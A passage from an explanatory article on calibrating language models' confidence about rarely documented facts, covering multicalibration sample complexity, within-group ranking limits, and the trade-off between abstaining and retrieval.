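The total effort depends on how the developer finds the questions. If a group makes up 1% of what users ask, a random sample must contain about 29,000 questions to include 290 from that group. Choosing entities by a popularity proxy such as page views avoids the need for such a large sample, but page views hardly distinguish one rare entity from another.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the number of examples needed grows as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ordinary calibration requires a number roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Multicalibration requires roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$ if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so halving the error takes about eight times as many examples instead of four. If the number of groups is fixed, multicalibration also requires roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

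The rarest facts are also the hardest to label, because someone has to find a reliable source for each answer. Using another language model to judge the answers without a source is risky, since it may not have learned the facts either. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses weaker labels to estimate and correct calibration errors, without a clean calibration set. The researchers could check the estimates on an artificial task because they knew how the weak labels related to the true ones. When a language model judges obscure facts, researchers may not know how its mistakes are distributed.

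A correction can also go out of date or fail on new kinds of question. Fedorova and colleagues found that each correction worked best on the question set used to fit it, although those that used features of the reasoning transferred well to other sets.

### Correcting confidence doesn't improve ranking within a group

Even a perfect correction for a group may not help a user decide which of its answers to trust. In the 900/100 example, separate corrections would give common questions a confidence of 75% and rare ones 25%. AUROC over all 1,000 answers would rise from 0.50 to about 0.61, because rare answers, which are more often wrong, would have lower confidence. Within the rare group, AUROC would stay at 0.50, since all 100 answers would still have the same confidence, although 25 are right and 75 are wrong.

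The same is true when confidence varies within a group. Correcting confidence with a rising curve changes the scores but keeps their order, and binning can make matters worse by giving the same score to answers that previously had different ones.

Separating right answers from wrong ones within a group requires more information about each answer, such as the reasoning features in Fedorova and colleagues' study. Co-occurrence counts improved AUROC in Ni and colleagues' tests, and *Beyond the Final Layer* found useful information in LLaMA3's earlier layers.

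### When to abstain or look the fact up

A system can use corrected confidence to decide when not to answer, for example by answering only if its confidence is at least 60%. In the 900/100 example, the uncorrected model would answer all 1,000 questions and get 300 wrong. With separate corrections, it would decline the 100 rare ones, which avoids 75 wrong answers but also loses 25 right ones.

Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer and the system has no reliable source to consult. A question about an undocumented birthday is a clear case. But a system that declines every question about rare entities is useless to someone interested in them.

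If a good source exists, looking the fact up is usually better because it can raise accuracy. Suppose a search leads to the right answer 80% of the time for both common and rare entities. Searching for the 100 rare facts would raise the expected number of right answers from 25 to 80, while searching for 100 of the common ones would raise it only from 75 to 80. A system limited to 100 searches should therefore use them on the rare questions, but it can't tell which ones they are if its confidence is 70% for everything.

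GPT-Neo models did better on poorly documented facts when researchers gave them a paragraph containing the answer, but a real search might find nothing or return a page about someone with the same name. A system that uses retrieval would also need a new estimate of its accuracy, because a correction fitted to answers from memory doesn't apply to answers based on search results.
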